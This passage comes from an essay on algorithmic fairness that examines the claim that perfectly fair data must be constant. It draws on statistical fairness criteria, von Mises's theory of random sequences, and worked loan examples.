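Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, turn the two worldviews into simple equations. They write Y′ for the quality that matters and Y for the recorded label. "We're all equal" becomes Y′ ⊥ S, and "what you see is what you get" becomes Y′ = Y. A model *amplifies disparity* if the gap between groups in its predictions is larger than the gap in Y′. Yeom and Tschantz look for criteria that rule out amplification but still permit a perfectly accurate model:

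| Criterion | If groups are equal in Y′ but the records are biased | If the records are accurate but groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Prevents amplification and permits a perfect model | Prevents amplification but excludes a perfect model |
| Separation | Allows amplification | Prevents amplification and permits a perfect model |
| Sufficiency | Allows amplification | Allows amplification |

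Each worldview thus supports its own criterion, and using the wrong one has a price. Yeom and Tschantz prove that under Independence, accuracy averaged over the two groups can be at most

1 − ½ × (the gap between the groups in Y′)

Suppose that 60% of group A and 43% of group B would repay a loan. Because of this 17-point gap, a bank that must approve both groups at the same rate cannot exceed about 92% accuracy, averaged across the two groups. It reaches this limit if it predicts perfectly in A, where it approves 240 people, and also approves 60% of B. That is 360 people in B, of whom only 260 will repay. The other 100 get loans they can't pay back. Accuracy can fall much further in other cases. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of predicting physical strength, where a model may become useless if it must classify equal shares of men and women as strong.

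Equal outcome rates can also be unfair to the group that does better. Friedler and colleagues point out that if groups differ in the relevant quality, equalizing their outcome rates gives some members of the stronger group worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which Yeom and Tschantz cite, and ruled against an employer that had discarded the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in the scores.

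Yeom and Tschantz consider both worldviews "unlikely to be true in practice" and propose a range of hybrids in which part of the recorded gap is real and part is bias. Under any of these hybrids, premise 1 sets the wrong target. If half of the bank's 17-point gap were real, fair records would show a gap of about 8 points, and records with equal rates would be biased in favour of group B.

### Equal rates and unfair treatment

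Premise 1 might be false because data with equal rates might be unfair, or because data with unequal rates might be fair. Critics of Independence have mostly argued the first, but this does little to weaken Derr and Williamson's argument, which only requires equal rates to be necessary for fairness, not sufficient.

Equal outcome rates are not enough to make data fair. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, argue that a model can satisfy Independence and still treat an individual in a way that is "blatantly unfair". For example, they warn about doing business with the "wrong" members of a protected group, possibly to prove a point. A bank could approve half of each group by choosing the 200 members of A who will repay and the 300 members of B who won't. Its approval rates would be equal, but a year later its records would show that every borrower from A repaid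 and every borrower from B defaulted. A manager who never wanted to lend to B could then cite those records as a reason to stop.

Yeom and Tschantz describe a model that is always right about one group and always wrong about the other, although it gives both groups the favourable outcome half the time. Labels can be wrong in the same way. If, among the thousand loans, a clerk swapped the 1s and 0s for everyone in group B, the 300 people who repaid would be recorded as defaulters and the 300 defaulters as having repaid. The base rate in B would still be 50%, so the data would still count as fair to both A and B under premise 1, even though all 600 records for B would be false.

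Dwork and colleagues prefer a different standard: a model must treat people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. Räz (2022) proves in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that people can manipulate this standard too when models predict scores, so Independence is not the only criterion open to manipulation.

### Unequal rates without unfairness

Cases in which fair data have unequal rates are more dangerous to the argument. The cleanest examples come from Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person receives a coin at random, and then a random draw sends each person to room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each has a label with its exact chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Nobody could predict better, and the predictor ignores which room a person is in. Suppose that the coins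 fall exactly as often as their labels suggest:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Actual heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

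The predictions violate Independence, Separation and Sufficiency, but it is hard to say whom they treat unfairly. Hedden concludes that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness. Of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, he rules out all but a version of Sufficiency for risk scores. It requires, for instance, that in each room, 75% of the people with a score of 75% get heads.

Both rooms have the same base rate in this case, so it counts against Independence for predictions but not against premise 1. A variant in one of Hedden's footnotes is relevant to premise 1. In it, everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. Hedden uses the variant to ask whether a predictor may take people's rooms into account, but it also shows that labels can have unequal rates when nobody has recorded anything wrongly or mistreated anyone.

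Chance alone often produces smaller gaps. If we drew 400 of the 1,000 loan applicants by lot, the chance that exactly 200 of them had repaid would be about 5%. Taken literally, premise 1 implies that the records are unfair to almost any group chosen this way. Derr and Williamson avoid this by imagining infinitely many people, so that chance differences even out, and Hedden avoids it by comparing expected rates. Neither approach removes the difference between 10% and 30%, because that is a difference in expected rates.

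Hedden grants that rooms are nothing like races or sexes, since nobody has oppressed people for being in room A and the room has no influence on how a coin lands. But he argues that a single case, however unrealistic, is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary. He also allows that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness even if they aren't unfair in themselves. A defender of premise 1 might restrict it to groups with a history of mistreatment, for which unequal rates usually reflect some unfairness. But Derr and Williamson need the premise to hold for every group, and most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 groups of loan applicants are more like rooms than like races.

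Suppose that 10% of young drivers and 5% of older drivers have an accident in a given year. An accurate list of these accidents isn't unfair to young drivers. To equalise the rates, someone would have to delete real accidents or invent false ones. Whether an insurer may charge young drivers more is a separate question. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, derives separate fairness criteria for insurance pricing because he thinks the right measure depends on the field and on the harms people might suffer there. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, similarly distinguishes the fairness of a procedure from the justice of a distribution. An accurate list of accidents can be procedurally fair even if people object to the prices based on it.

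### Gaps that come from injustice

The accident and coin examples may seem too easy, because many real gaps have an unjust history. Premise 1 could be amended to require equal rates only where injustice explains the difference, but applying it would then take more than statistics. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect. Showing that a difference between groups is a bias therefore requires finding its cause and judging whether that cause is justified, which they call an ethical question that cannot be answered with data.

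*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example from Binns. Suppose a bank's records show that women have repaid loans less often than men. The same repayment rates could have different causes. Lenders may have been more lenient with men about late payments, in which case the records misrepresent how reliable women are. The paper calls this *measurement bias*. Or more women may be single parents, which makes it harder for them to repay. The records are then accurate but reflect a society that may be unjust, which the paper calls *life's bias*.

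Life's bias covers everything that turns equal potential at birth into unequal abilities later, and not all of it is unjust. Some philosophers think that parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this gives the children an advantage and is more common in some cultures. Hertweck and colleagues therefore consider a rule that imposes Independence if and only if groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has caused the differences between them. They reject this rule, though it seems reasonable, because of two counterexamples.

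The first case is about a painful disorder that shortens people's lives. Pollution raises the risk of the disorder, which would otherwise be the same for all fetuses. Discrimination has forced many mothers from a "green" group to live near chemical factories, so babies in that group have the disorder more often than babies in an "orange" group. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the child a migraine about once a month. Suppose a test predicts the disorder perfectly and flags 20 of 1,000 green fetuses and 10 of 1,000 orange ones. To equalise these numbers, doctors would have to leave ten sick green children untreated, give ten healthy orange children migraines, or combine the two. Equalising the rates would be wrong, even though the difference between the groups is thoroughly unjust, because every such change harms someone and helps nobody.

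The second counterexample is about drones that rescue people from a flood. The orange group mostly lives in a crowded city and the green group in thinly populated suburbs. A drone is more likely to save someone in the city, so a system that maximises the number of rescues might give orange people ten times the green group's chance of survival. Hertweck and colleagues suppose that people chose where to live, without injustice. They still think fairness calls for equal chances, because everyone deserves rescue equally. They admit that this example is weaker than the first, and that the best policy would probably sacrifice some equality to save more lives. In their view, the decision to impose equal rates should depend on how predictions distribute benefits and harms, as well as on whether the gap is just.

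Both examples concern decisions, but equal rates in the records wouldn't make anything fairer in either case. The medical records are accurate, and changing them would endanger the people society has wronged. The flood data are also accurate, and the case for equal chances gives no reason to alter them.

Someone could still argue that even accurate records of an unjust world are unfair, because they differ from the records a just world would have produced. Hertweck and colleagues discuss a version of this idea by Mitchell and co-authors, who compare the world as it is with the world "as it should and could be". Bothmann, Peters and Bischl make a similar proposal in *What Is Fairness?* (2022), measuring fairness against a fictitious, normatively desired world in which sensitive attributes have no causal effects. In that world, being a woman would not make anyone more likely to be a single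 parent or to miss a payment. If nothing else linked sex with repayment, men and women would repay equally often.

Premise 1 is probably most defensible under this proposal, since equal rates could plausibly hold in a just world even where they don't hold in ours. But a hospital that planned its treatments for a world without unequal pollution would overlook green children who are sick in this one. The proposal also removes only the effects of sensitive attributes. High earners could still repay more often than low earners, so even the fictitious world's labels would be unfair to some groups in the sense of premise 1.

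### What the argument loses without premise 1

Derr and Williamson acknowledge much of this. They write that fairness and randomness are equivalent only because of the "very reductionist perspective" on fairness in fair machine learning, and that the equivalence leaves out aspects of both ideas. They also describe fairness as a contested idea whose definition depends on context. They make these concessions just before their remarks on perfectly fair data, which they don't qualify in the same way.

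Whether data with the same rate of 1s in every group must be constant does not depend on premise 1. But if premise 1 is false, the result is only about equal rates and implies nothing about fairness. A banker who thinks records are fair when they are accurate could call a correct list of repayments perfectly fair data and use it to predict who will repay next year.

The argument also does not apply to people who, like Rateike and colleagues, expect equal outcome rates only across social groups. It is effective against someone who considers any difference in rates unfair, regardless of the groups or the cause.

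## Fairness to a group as randomness in von Mises's sense

To check premise 1, we compare the rate of 1s in the whole population with the rate in a group. Richard von Mises (1883–1953), an applied mathematician and philosopher, based his definition of a random sequence on the same comparison. According to Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen's *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, he believed that probability theory should be about random sequences, just as geometry is about lines and planes. In 1919 he called such a sequence a *collective*. He took it to be infinite, as geometers do with lines.

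Hardly anyone uses von Mises's theory today, because most mathematicians preferred the simpler axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. Derr and Williamson return to von Mises because Kolmogorov's axioms don't specify what a probability refers to. For von Mises, a probability is a frequency in a long series of repeated events, so one can check independence from a group by counting people's records.

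### The two conditions

A collective of 0s and 1s must meet two conditions. Let x(i) be the i-th outcome, and let # mean "the number of". The first condition is that the share of 1s approaches a limit p as the sequence gets longer:

#{i ≤ n : x(i) = 1} / n → p as n → ∞

This limit is the probability of a 1. Some sequences have no such limit. If a sequence runs one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the share of 1s swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

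The second condition involves *selection rules*. In Derr and Williamson's version, a selection rule s is itself a sequence of 0s and 1s, with infinitely many 1s. It selects the i-th outcome if s(i) = 1 and skips it if s(i) = 0. The selected outcomes must have the same limit as the whole sequence:

#{i ≤ n : x(i) = 1 and s(i) = 1} / #{i ≤ n : s(i) = 1} → p as n → ∞

This must hold for every rule s on some list S, and the sequence is then a collective with respect to S.

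Von Mises had gamblers in mind. Suppose a coin produced the sequence 101010…, where 1 means heads. The share of heads approaches one half, so the first condition holds. But a gambler who bets on heads only at odd-numbered tosses always wins. The second condition excludes such sequences. *Randomness* explains that in a collective, a gambler who bets fixed amounts at fixed odds cannot profit in the long run by choosing when to bet.

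*Roots of Randomness* gives three examples of ways to choose which tosses to bet on. A gambler might bet only on prime-numbered tosses. One who thinks tails must be "due" might bet only after nine heads in a row. Another might toss a second coin each time and bet on the first only when the second lands heads. None of these systems should help. Von Mises compared his condition to the law of conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion machines. He thought long experience of failure supports both principles.

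### Group membership as a selection rule

Derr and Williamson apply these ideas to a colony of infinitely many penguins. Let f(i) be 1 if penguin i has the flu, and let s(i) be 1 if it is female. The sequence s can serve as a selection rule that picks out the females. If flu is as common among them as in the whole colony, then flu is random with respect to sex.

For example, the colony might repeat this pattern forever:

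| Penguin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flu | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the penguins have the flu, and so do half of the females, so flu is random with respect to sex. But it isn't random in the everyday sense, since anyone who spotted the pattern could predict every case. A rule that selects penguins 1, 2, 5, 6 and so on finds only sick ones. Whether a sequence is random therefore depends on which selection rules are considered.

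We can replace the penguins with the bank's applicants. If 60% of group A and 43% of group B repay, a gambler who gets even odds on every loan can profit by betting on repayment only when the applicant belongs to A. If both groups repaid at the same rate, choosing bets by group would give the gambler no advantage.

Of the three betting systems, the second coin is the most similar to group membership. *Roots of Randomness* notes that this example relies heavily on the word "independent", because strings or magnets might connect the two coins. An applicant's group and the chance of repayment can be connected in many more ways than two coins can, so whether selecting a group changes the frequency is an empirical question.

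Derr and Williamson call a collective *fair* with respect to a set of sensitive groups if selecting any of these groups leaves the frequency of 1s unchanged. They then state the proposition that a sequence with a limiting frequency is fair with respect to a set of groups if and only if it is random with respect to the same groups.

This definition nearly matches the product rule for statistical independence. Derr and Williamson prove that the two are equivalent when the group's share of the population has a limit above zero. They can differ when that share shrinks to zero. Suppose half of an infinite colony has the flu, including every penguin whose number is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). These penguins make up 0% of the colony in the limit, so the product rule holds, as 0 = 0 × ½. But if a rule selects only these penguins, 100% of those selected are sick, so the colony fails von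 Mises's condition. A selection rule must also select infinitely many individuals, so the condition cannot be applied to a group of twenty penguins.

Derr and Williamson also simplify von Mises's theory by fixing each selection rule in advance. Von Mises let the selection of an outcome depend on the outcomes before it, as in the system of waiting for nine heads. The simplification suits sensitive groups, since an applicant's sex doesn't depend on whether earlier applicants repaid. It also makes no difference to perfectly fair data, because the positions that a rule based on earlier outcomes selects from a given sequence form one of the groups to which the data must be fair.

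### One definition, three criteria

Derr and Williamson obtain Independence, Separation and Sufficiency from the same definition by changing the sequence. Suppose that the bank's applicants repeat the following pattern forever:

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

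Independence concerns the sequence of all predictions. For Separation, the labels first act as a selection rule that keeps only the predictions for people who repaid. For Sufficiency, the predictions act as a selection rule that keeps only the labels of people whom the model expected to repay. In each case, one then asks whether selecting a group changes the frequency of 1s:

| Criterion | Sequence | From the first eight applicants | 1s in A | 1s in B |
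|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | All predictions | 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Separation | Predictions for people who repaid | 1 0 1 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Sufficiency | Labels of people predicted to repay | 1 0 1 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Premise 1 | All labels | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 50% | 50% |

The model satisfies Independence but neither of the other two criteria. (A model that passed these tests would also have to pass them for people who did not repay and for people with a prediction of 0.) The labels are fair to both groups, so the model is at fault, because it guesses at random in A and is always right in B.

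### Why the usual kind of randomness is not enough

When statisticians assume that data are random, they usually mean, unlike von Mises, that the data are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. Every data point comes from the same probability distribution, and none gives any information about another. In the penguin colony, each penguin would have its own random variable that determines whether it gets the flu. The penguins would then be random relative to one another, but the assumption doesn't involve their sex or any other group.

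I.i.d. data can therefore be unfair to a group. Suppose each new applicant has a 40% chance of belonging to A and a 60% chance of belonging to B, regardless of who came before. Members of A repay with a probability of 60% and members of B with a probability of about 43%. Overall, each applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, independently of the others. The labels alone are therefore indistinguishable from tosses of a fair coin, but by premise 1 they are unfair to both groups.

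This is consistent with a theorem that Doob proved in 1936. As Bienvenu and colleagues explain, choosing outcomes from an i.i.d. sequence by a selection rule yields a subsequence with the same distribution. The theorem applies to rules that use only the position of an outcome and the outcomes before it. A gambler who knows only the past repayments therefore has no advantage over the bank, but seeing each applicant's group before betting provides one, because group membership is new information about the applicant.

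Data can also be fair to a group without being i.i.d. The penguins' flu followed a rigid pattern, but it was equally common in both sexes. Derr and Williamson call the two kinds of randomness "orthogonal". The textbook assumption that training data are i.i.d. therefore does not imply that the data are fair to any group.

### What the equivalence adds

Derr and Williamson's proposition follows directly from the definitions, because the same equation defines being random with respect to a group and being fair to it. The proposition is still useful, because it lets people who study fairness use some results from a century of mathematical work on random sequences. Premise 3, for example, adapts an objection that Erich Kamke raised against von Mises. Abraham Wald proved that collectives exist for any countable list of rules, so data can be fair to any countable list of infinite groups.

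Jean Ville's famous objection to collectives has little force here. As Bienvenu and Shen (2018) describe in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, Ville constructed, for any countable list of selection rules, a sequence that satisfies both conditions with a limit of one half, although the 1s never outnumber the 0s. A gambler who can vary the stakes can win unlimited amounts against such a sequence, so it hardly seems random. This is a problem for a full definition of randomness, but Independence, Separation and Sufficiency only compare rates, and Ville's sequence has the right rate in all the subsequences selected by the rules.

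Von Mises's reasons for his second condition are harder to apply to fairness. He could appeal to the many gamblers whose systems had failed, but nobody has similar evidence that group membership is useless for predicting who will repay a loan. The condition describes how coin tosses behave, but when applied to sensitive groups it expresses what someone thinks ought to happen. The equivalence therefore gives no reason to expect real data, or the data of a just world, to be random with respect to any particular group.

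Calling perfectly fair data "totally random" can also mislead, because such data need not be noisy. An endless sequence of 1s passes every selection rule, yet it is completely predictable.

### The trouble with infinite sequences

No bank has infinitely many applicants, and philosophers have long criticised definitions of probability that rely on infinite sequences. The best-known critic is Alan Hájek, whose *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* attacks the view that an event has probability p if its frequency would approach p in an infinite series of trials. As Steeger (2022) summarises the criticism in *Hypothetical Frequencies as Approximations*, anyone who holds this view must believe strange, empirically untestable claims about infinite sequences that never occur.

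Hájek argues that a limiting frequency depends on the order of the sequence, which is especially awkward for fairness. Suppose infinitely many people in each group repay and infinitely many do not. If the bank lists its applicants so that people who repaid and people who didn't alternate within each group, both base rates are 50% and the data are fair. If it relists the same people with nine who repaid before each one who didn't in group A, the base rate in A rises to 90%. The data are now unfair, although nobody's label or group has changed. Reordering a finite list never changes its base rates.

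Limits also don't depend on what happens in any finite period. A bank could reject its first million applicants from B and then approve half of each group forever. Its decisions would satisfy Independence in the limit without making up for the first million rejections.

Derr and Williamson acknowledge, citing Hájek, that the legitimacy of infinite sequences is debated. They reply that any mathematical description of the world needs some idealisation, and that von Mises at least states his openly, while Kolmogorov's axioms include no such statement. This is true of the axioms but a little unfair to Kolmogorov. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, point out that his book spends two pages on how the axioms relate to experience. The book retains an older principle, named after Antoine-Augustin Cournot, that an event of very small probability, singled out in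 advance, will not happen. In any case, von Mises's openness makes his idealisation easier to criticise but doesn't answer the objections to infinite sequences.

Steeger offers a better defence by treating the limit as an approximate description of a finite frequency rather than an exact description of an imaginary infinite sequence. For example, the ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume approaches zero as the sphere grows, so zero is a good approximation for very large spheres even though there is no infinite sphere. Similarly, a probability of one half can mean that the observed frequency lies within some chosen margin of 50%. Steeger accepts that infinite sequences have the ordering problem, but takes this as a reason to ignore them and keep only the limiting value.

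To make this work, Steeger drops von Mises's second condition and keeps the first. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) also defends von Mises's limits but finds the second condition unnecessary, because one can derive Kolmogorov's axioms without it. Derr and Williamson need the second condition because they identify it with fairness, but they don't need it to define probability. They could adopt Steeger's definition and still ask whether a frequency stays about the same when one selects only the women.

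Their own advice for real data is similar. They assume that the frequencies in a long enough sequence are close to the limits, an assumption they call "crucial and debatable", and compare the observed frequencies. They describe the resulting criteria as reinterpretations of the existing ones.

The argument against perfectly fair data doesn't depend on infinite sequences either, because one can state premise 1 for the thousand loans by counting. Counting avoids the ordering problem but brings back the small chance differences.

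## Why data fair to every group must be constant

Premise 3 has a short proof for infinite sequences, another for probabilities and a third for a finite list of people. The proofs don't all exclude the same data. The first two rely on groups defined by the outcome itself, which can look like cheating, but the third doesn't.

### Infinite sequences

In the penguin colony, where flu followed a pattern, one rule selected only sick penguins. Kamke (1933) argued in *Über neuere Begründungen der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, a report on recent foundations of probability theory, that such a rule always exists, even for a sequence with no pattern.

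Suppose that a bank has an infinite sequence of applicants and that the share who repay approaches 50%. Consider the collection of all infinite sets of positions in the sequence, which includes the even positions, the prime positions and countless sets that nobody could describe. *Roots of Randomness* presents the argument that one can form this collection before knowing any outcomes, because it leaves nothing out. Later the outcomes arrive, with 1 for each applicant who repays, and the 1s are at positions 2, 3, 7, 10 and so on. That set of positions was already in the collection. Everyone in the group it selects repays, so the frequency of 1s there is 1 instead of one half, and the data are not fair to every group.

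Von Mises replied that this rule is inadmissible because it uses the outcomes to decide which outcomes to select. But the problem remains even if rules may use only an outcome's position and the outcomes before it, as the logician Alonzo Church pointed out in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*. If any mathematical function can serve as a rule, one of them still selects exactly the 1s. If the 1s fall on tosses 2, 3, 7, 10 and so on, for example, that rule is "bet on tosses 2, 3, 7, 10 and so on", which uses only positions. Church concluded that under this definition no random sequence has a probability other than 0 or 1. He credited the point to four authors, including Kamke and Erhard Tornier, who made it first, in 1929.

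Even a probability of 0 or 1 does not guarantee that data is fair to every group. Suppose every applicant repays except those whose number is a power of two. The share who repay approaches 100%, but infinitely many applicants default, and the repayment frequency is 0 in the group formed by a rule that selects only them.

The exact result follows from applying Kamke's argument to both outcomes. If a sequence contains infinitely many 1s, some rule selects only 1s, so the limit has to be 1, and in the same way infinitely many 0s require a limit of 0. As Kuyper (2018) points out in *An introduction to (algorithmic) randomness*, any infinite sequence must contain infinitely many 1s or infinitely many 0s. A fair sequence can't contain both, because its limit can't be both 1 and 0. One outcome therefore occurs only finitely often, so the sequence is constant from some point on.

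All such sequences pass the test, because limits do not depend on any finite beginning. Data in which the first million applicants default and everyone after them repays therefore count as totally random.

They are not fair to the first million applicants, however. Derr and Williamson require selection rules to pick infinitely many people, but they define fairness through a version of independence that also allows finite groups. For a finite group, the limit is simply the group's own rate. The first million have a rate of 0 in a population with a rate of 1. A group of one person has a rate of either 0 or 1, depending on that person's label, and this must equal the rate for everyone. If finite groups count, then, all labels must be the same from the very beginning. By these definitions, perfect fairness is slightly stricter than total randomness, although Derr and Williamson treat them as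 the same thing. (The empty group has to be left out. Derr and Williamson set 0/0 equal to 0, so an endless run of 1s would otherwise be unfair to a group with no members.)

### Probabilities

The proof in standard probability theory takes one line. Let E be the event that an applicant repays, and suppose that E is independent of every event. E is itself an event, so it must be independent of itself:

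P(E) = P(E and E) = P(E) · P(E)

The first equality holds because "repaid and repaid" means the same as "repaid". The second is the definition of independence. P(E) therefore equals its own square, so it must be 0 or 1. *Self-independence of random event* (Soch, 2024) gives the same proof for events in general.

Among the thousand loans, the group "those who repaid" has 500 members. The share of applicants who belong to this group and repaid is 0.5, but the share who belong to the group multiplied by the share who repaid is 0.5 times 0.5, or 0.25. The group's base rate of repayment is 100%, compared with 50% for all applicants.

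Random's *Independence*, a chapter of an online probability course, also proves the converse, that an event with probability 0 or 1 is independent of every other event. By the product rule, labels are therefore fair to every group exactly when the base rate is 0 or 1. This condition allows some data that von Mises's condition excludes, such as a sequence in which only applicants numbered by powers of two default, since they make up 0% of the population. The two conditions agree for the thousand loans, where a single applicant is 0.1% of the population.

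Many people will object to this proof because fairness research is supposed to protect groups like women or ethnic minorities, and "those who repaid" is not that kind of group. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) want models to be fair to a very large number of groups, but they say nobody can demand fairness to all of them. Otherwise, one could accuse any model that makes mistakes of being unfair to the people it misclassified. They compare this to overfitting, the error of treating accidents in a dataset as real patterns. They make a similar criticism of an earlier audit method, by Zhang and Neill, that searches all possible subgroups for signs of discrimination.

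A natural response is to remove "those who repaid", and any other group defined by its outcomes, from the list of groups.

### A proof that ignores the outcomes

For a finite population, removing those groups doesn't help. Suppose only that every group of 400 applicants has the same rate of repayment. Pick any two of the thousand applicants and call them Ana and Ben. Then pick any 399 of the other 998 applicants, and form two groups:

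- the 399 and Ana
- the 399 and Ben

Both groups have 400 members, so by assumption the same number of people repaid in each. The groups share 399 members and differ only in that one includes Ana and the other Ben, so either both of them repaid or neither did. Ana and Ben could be any two applicants, so all 1,000 labels are the same.

In a population of n people, the proof works for any group size k from 1 to n − 1, not just 400. It fails when k equals n because nobody is left outside the group to swap in. It also works for labels other than 0 and 1. For example, if the average amount repaid is the same in every group of 400, every applicant repaid the same amount.

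The proof doesn't select people by their outcomes. The bank could list every group of 400 before the first payment was due. Some of these groups will turn out to contain only people who repaid, but the proof doesn't depend on them, because it works equally well with groups of 600. Since 500 applicants repaid and 500 did not, every group of 600 includes at least 100 of each. These groups still can't all have the same repayment rate unless the labels are constant.

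A group of one has a repayment rate of 0% or 100%, never 50%, so the bank's records are unfair to each of the thousand applicants considered alone. They are also unfair to every group of 999, which leaves out one person. If that person repaid, the group's rate is 499 out of 999, or 49.95%, and if not, it is 500 out of 999, or 50.05%.

The same proof applies to a model's predictions, but the result depends on the criterion. Only Independence requires a model that is fair to every group to make the same prediction for everyone. Separation requires one prediction for everyone who repaid and one for everyone who did not. For the thousand loans, this allows four models: one that is always right, one that is always wrong, one that always predicts 1 and one that always predicts 0. Sufficiency allows only the first two. A perfect predictor satisfies both Separation and Sufficiency, which fits Kearns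 and colleagues' remark that the complaint about misclassified people applies to any *imperfect* model.

### Which data are left

The proofs leave slightly different sets of data, depending on how one models the population and which groups count:

| Population | Groups that count | Data fair to all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Every group of at least one person | All labels are equal |
| Infinite sequence | Every group of at least one person | All labels are equal |
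| Infinite sequence | Every group with infinitely many members | All labels are equal from some point on |
| Any, with probabilities | Every event, using the product rule | The base rate is exactly 0 or 1 |

This makes precise the claim that perfectly fair data do not exist or are trivial. They do not exist in any of these settings if the base rate is strictly between 0 and 1. If the base rate is 0 or 1, they can exist but are trivial, because the labels are constant or have exceptions too rare to affect the overall rate. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible columns of labels for the thousand applicants, exactly two are fair to every group.

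A bank that knows some of its borrowers repaid and others did not can therefore ignore the trivial case. To make its records perfectly fair, the bank would have to change 500 labels, and the total of repaid loans would no longer be 500.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to compare people's chances instead of their recorded outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides each applicant's label. If the expected rate is the same in every group of 400, exchanging Ana for Ben shows that they have the same chance of repaying, and the same argument covers every other applicant. But that chance can be 50%, and then the labels will almost certainly vary. Kearns and colleagues mention a similar standard of individual fairness, which uses groups of one and treats a person's "rate" as the chance that a randomised model accepts them. Premise 1, however, is about the labels in the data. Once the coins have landed,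 about half the applicants have a 1, and by premise 1 the records are unfair both to them and to the rest.

### Small deviations

Exact equality is a lot to ask of real data, so it might seem that the result would go away if fairness allowed small differences. For the thousand loans, the possible rates in a group depend on its size:

| Size of group | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
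|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 400 | 0% | 100% |
| 500 | 0% | 100% |
| 600 | 17% | 83% |
| 900 | 44% | 56% |
| 999 | 49.95% | 50.05% |

The 500 applicants who repaid form a group with a rate of 100%, and the 500 who did not form a group with a rate of 0%. To call these records fair to every group, the bank would have to tolerate a gap of 50 percentage points between a group's rate and the overall rate. At any other base rate, the largest gap is wider. If 900 of the thousand applicants had repaid, the 100 who did not would be 90 points below the overall rate. Whenever labels vary, some group has a rate of 0% and another has a rate of 100%, and the overall rate is at least 50 points away from one of them. A tolerance of 49 points therefore excludes exactly the same data as a tolerance of zero.

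A tolerance that takes size into account does better. Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and require the product to stay below a chosen limit. They apply this to a model's decisions, but it works for labels too. A single applicant, with a gap of 50 points and a share of 0.1%, scores only 0.0005. The group "those who repaid" scores 0.5 times 0.5, or 0.25. No group scores higher, because removing someone who repaid or adding someone who did not would lower the product. In general, the highest score is

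p · (1 − p)

where p is the base rate. With a limit of 0.01, at most 10 of the thousand labels can differ from the rest, so the data are no longer constant but still nearly so. A limit of 0.25 allows any data at all. Records in which half the applicants repaid fail under every limit below that.

The bank could also consider only groups of at least 900 applicants, and then no gap would be larger than about 6 points. But this would leave out women, ethnic minorities and most of the other groups that fairness research tries to protect, because they are much smaller than 90% of the population.

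Allowing some tolerance makes much more difference if the data must be fair to most groups rather than every group. If half of the thousand applicants repaid, about 95% of all groups of 500 have a repayment rate between 47% and 53%, whatever else is true of the records. Ordinary, varied data are therefore close to fair to the great majority of groups of that size.

This result depends on requiring fairness to every possible group, just as the corresponding result for infinite sequences depends on allowing every possible rule for selecting terms. Church found that if only rules a computer could carry out are allowed, random sequences exist for every probability. They aren't rare, since an endless series of fair coin tosses produces one with probability 1.

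## Which groups may be counted

Data that is fair to every group must be constant, but this is only a problem for fairness if every group has a claim to equal rates, as Premise 2 assumes. Von Mises faced a similar demand when Kamke argued that collectives don't exist because one could select all the 1s. Von Mises replied that some selections are not allowed, and the same may be true of some groups.

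### Von Mises's answer to Kamke

Von Mises considered Kamke's rule inadmissible because it uses the outcomes it selects, but Kamke's argument assumes that the set of 1s exists before the first toss. The logician Michiel van Lambalgen explains why this did not persuade von Mises in *Roots of Randomness*, a chapter of his 1987 thesis. Kamke treated the set of 1s as just as available as the set of prime numbers. Von Mises thought that a sequence comes into being toss by toss, so there is no set of 1s to choose beforehand. Even if all these sets exist from the start, we need the outcomes to find the right one.

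Kamke concluded that collectives are impossible, but von Mises had already used almost the same reasoning to conclude that they are unpredictable. He argued that no formula can give the terms of a collective, because a gambler who knew the formula could bet only on the 1s.

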